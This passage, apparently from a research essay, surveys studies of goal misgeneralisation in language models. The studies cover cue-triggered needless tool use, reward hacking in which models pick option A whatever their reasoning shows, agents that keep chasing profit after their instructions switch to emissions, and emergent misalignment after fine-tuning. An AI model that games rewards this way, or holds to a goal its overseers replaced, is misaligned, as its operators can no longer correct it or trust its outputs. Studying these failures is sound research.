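After training on tagged questions, the model searched 39.2 percentage points more often when the tag was present. This was hard to see from accuracy, because the same model scored 84.4% without the tag. It could search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. This is a borderline case by Shah and colleagues' definition, because although the model has learned a bad reason to search, its behaviour is still mostly consistent with the goal of solving the problem.

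Yang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool the model has learned to use well. Tags that suggested programming produced no comparable rise in needless Python use on the maths problems. The model's accuracy on those problems had stayed flat during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. It also seems that the cue must suit the tool, since programming tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The model had evidently learned some association between web labels and searching in earlier training, and the reward strengthened it.

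With another cue, the effect on harder maths problems was 21.7 points when the cue always accompanied factual questions, about 12 points when it did so 80% or 90% of the time, and zero at 70%. Each result comes from a single training run of 30 steps, so the apparent threshold between 70% and 80% is uncertain.

The penalty in the last row came from a second model that judged whether each tool call was necessary. Unlike the balanced queries that Harutyunyan and colleagues used, this remedy can be applied without knowing which cue is the shortcut, but it needs a reliable judge of the intended reason for acting.

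Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) report a clearer case of a wrong goal in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models with the correct answer always at option A, then tested the models with the correct answers in random positions. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and scored 31%, whereas after training with shuffled options it chose A 26% of the time and scored 82%.

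The models could still do the maths, but their choices followed position. In a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, the written reasoning contained the correct number but the final choice was wrong in 19% of cases, compared with none after shuffled training. When a language model acted as judge, the figures were 66% and 6%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. By contrast, prompted models misled by the same kind of pattern have written reasoning that supports the wrong option.

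The habit of choosing A also carried over to other subjects. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights chose A on 77% of 50 general-knowledge questions, up from 27%. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights mostly kept solving the problems, although choosing A would have earned the same reward.

### From ambiguous labels to ambiguous goals

The inference from shortcuts in classifiers to unintended goals can be set out in four steps:

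1. The examples or rewards fit both the intended goal and another goal.
2. Something other than those examples or rewards must then determine which goal the model follows.
3. The model is competent enough to pursue the other goal in situations where the two goals conflict.
4. Good behaviour in situations where the goals agree is therefore no evidence of which one the model has learned.

Whether two goals fit equally well depends on the set of examples. This is easy to judge for Gopher's ten dialogues but hard for the training of a commercial model, which contains many situations that distinguish most pairs of goals. If the two goals do fit equally well, the second step follows for any learner, prompted or trained. The third step is an empirical claim, and greater ability doesn't consistently make it more or less likely to hold. Yang and colleagues' model formed a shortcut only where it had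 become competent, but the larger Qwen models could solve the maths problems and mostly did.

The conclusion is only that someone has to test the model where the goals conflict, not that the model has the wrong goal. A prompted model and a trained one may also settle the same ambiguity differently. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares three ways of making Llama 3.3 adopt 15 historical characters. An instruction succeeded 100% of the time and fine-tuning 98.4%, but putting 32 facts in the prompt succeeded only 50.4% of the time. The facts worked 80% to 100% of the time for more famous characters and never for some obscure ones, so prompting with facts again depended heavily on what the model had learned in pretraining.

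### Whether a prompted goal lasts

One objection is that a prompted goal disappears with the prompt, whereas a trained goal stays in the weights. That is true of Gopher, which would stop asking what 6 is if someone replaced the ten dialogues in its prompt.

Trained goals seem harder to remove. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts about Hitler, then put contrary examples in its prompt, such as the answer that an AI has no body and so doesn't wear glasses. These examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes of fine-tuning, but only 14% after five. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, 200 more training steps with shuffled answer options restored some models but not others. Two of the three copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions.

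Old goals can also influence new ones. Brown and Young (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained many of them to find a different one. After the second stage, these agents still favoured features of the first object, even when those features were not part of the new goal.

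But a model may keep pursuing a goal after the instruction that set it is removed, if the record of its earlier actions remains in the prompt. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models manage a simulated stock portfolio for 15 rounds with instructions to maximise profit. They then edited the instructions to make minimising emissions the goal, but left the record of earlier rounds in the prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did the version of Sonnet that reasons before it acts. Messages in the simulation also urged the models to favour profit after the instructions changed, which may have contributed, although these models had resisted such pressure when nothing in their record supported it.

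An agent's record of its current task can therefore act as demonstrations, just as retrieved records of earlier tasks can. In a related test, most of the models adopted some of a weaker model's mistakes when they took over its portfolio, and only GPT-5.1 consistently avoided this across versions of the test. A prompted goal lasts as long as its traces remain in the context, which may be a long time for an agent with a long task or a stored memory.

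Trained behaviour isn't always stable either. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but the effect depended largely on response length. When response lengths were similar, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. The more basic reply to the objection is that the four steps describe how a model settles on a goal, not how long it keeps it.

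### Whether "goal" is the right word

Another objection is that "goal" is too strong a word for a pattern in text. In all ten of Gopher's example dialogues, the computer's first reply begins with "What's". A model that had learned "begin the first reply with 'What's', then ask for any values still missing" would behave exactly as Gopher did. Shah and colleagues can accept this, because their definition requires only behaviour that fits a goal. But then calling the pattern a goal adds no new predictions.

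Emergent misalignment can also be over-described. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) conclude that fine-tuning spreads harmful behaviour by similarity, rather than giving the model the general evil character that some researchers propose. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code and found that harmful answers became less common the further a question was from the training data, as measured by the original model's activations. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.745, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always falls as distance grows. With an instruction to be evil, the correlation was −0.082, and with eight demonstrations of evil answers, it was +0.429.

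The comparison with prompting is weaker than it appears from those numbers. The eight demonstrations weren't about code, yet the researchers apparently measured distance from the insecure code in all three cases. There is little reason to expect a prompted model's answers to depend on distance from data it never saw. The results behind the averages also differ widely between models. In one of the four, the instruction to be evil gave −0.663, about the same as fine-tuning. Putting the insecure code itself in the prompt would be a fairer test.

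Models that take on a character from a prompt may be knowingly role-playing. Berczi and colleagues say that their prompted models often inferred that the user wanted them to adopt a character, and that this is largely role-play. They say early experiments suggest that fine-tuned models adopt a character more fully. The difference may not matter to someone who receives harmful advice, but it affects predictions about the model's behavior. A model that is role-playing for the user should stop when the prompt shows that the user wants something else, as Gemini did when a system message marked the harmful text as evidence.

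The word "goal" is more useful when it predicts choices in situations unlike the examples. Brown and Young tested this by placing their agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some in shapes and colours that no agent had trained on. For each agent they gave every object a score, with

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

They estimated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although training had not rewarded consistent preferences. These agents are small networks in simple mazes, so the result doesn't show that language models have goals in the same sense. A comparable test for Gopher would need many tasks in which a model aiming to ask a question would reply differently from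 one aiming to begin with "What's".
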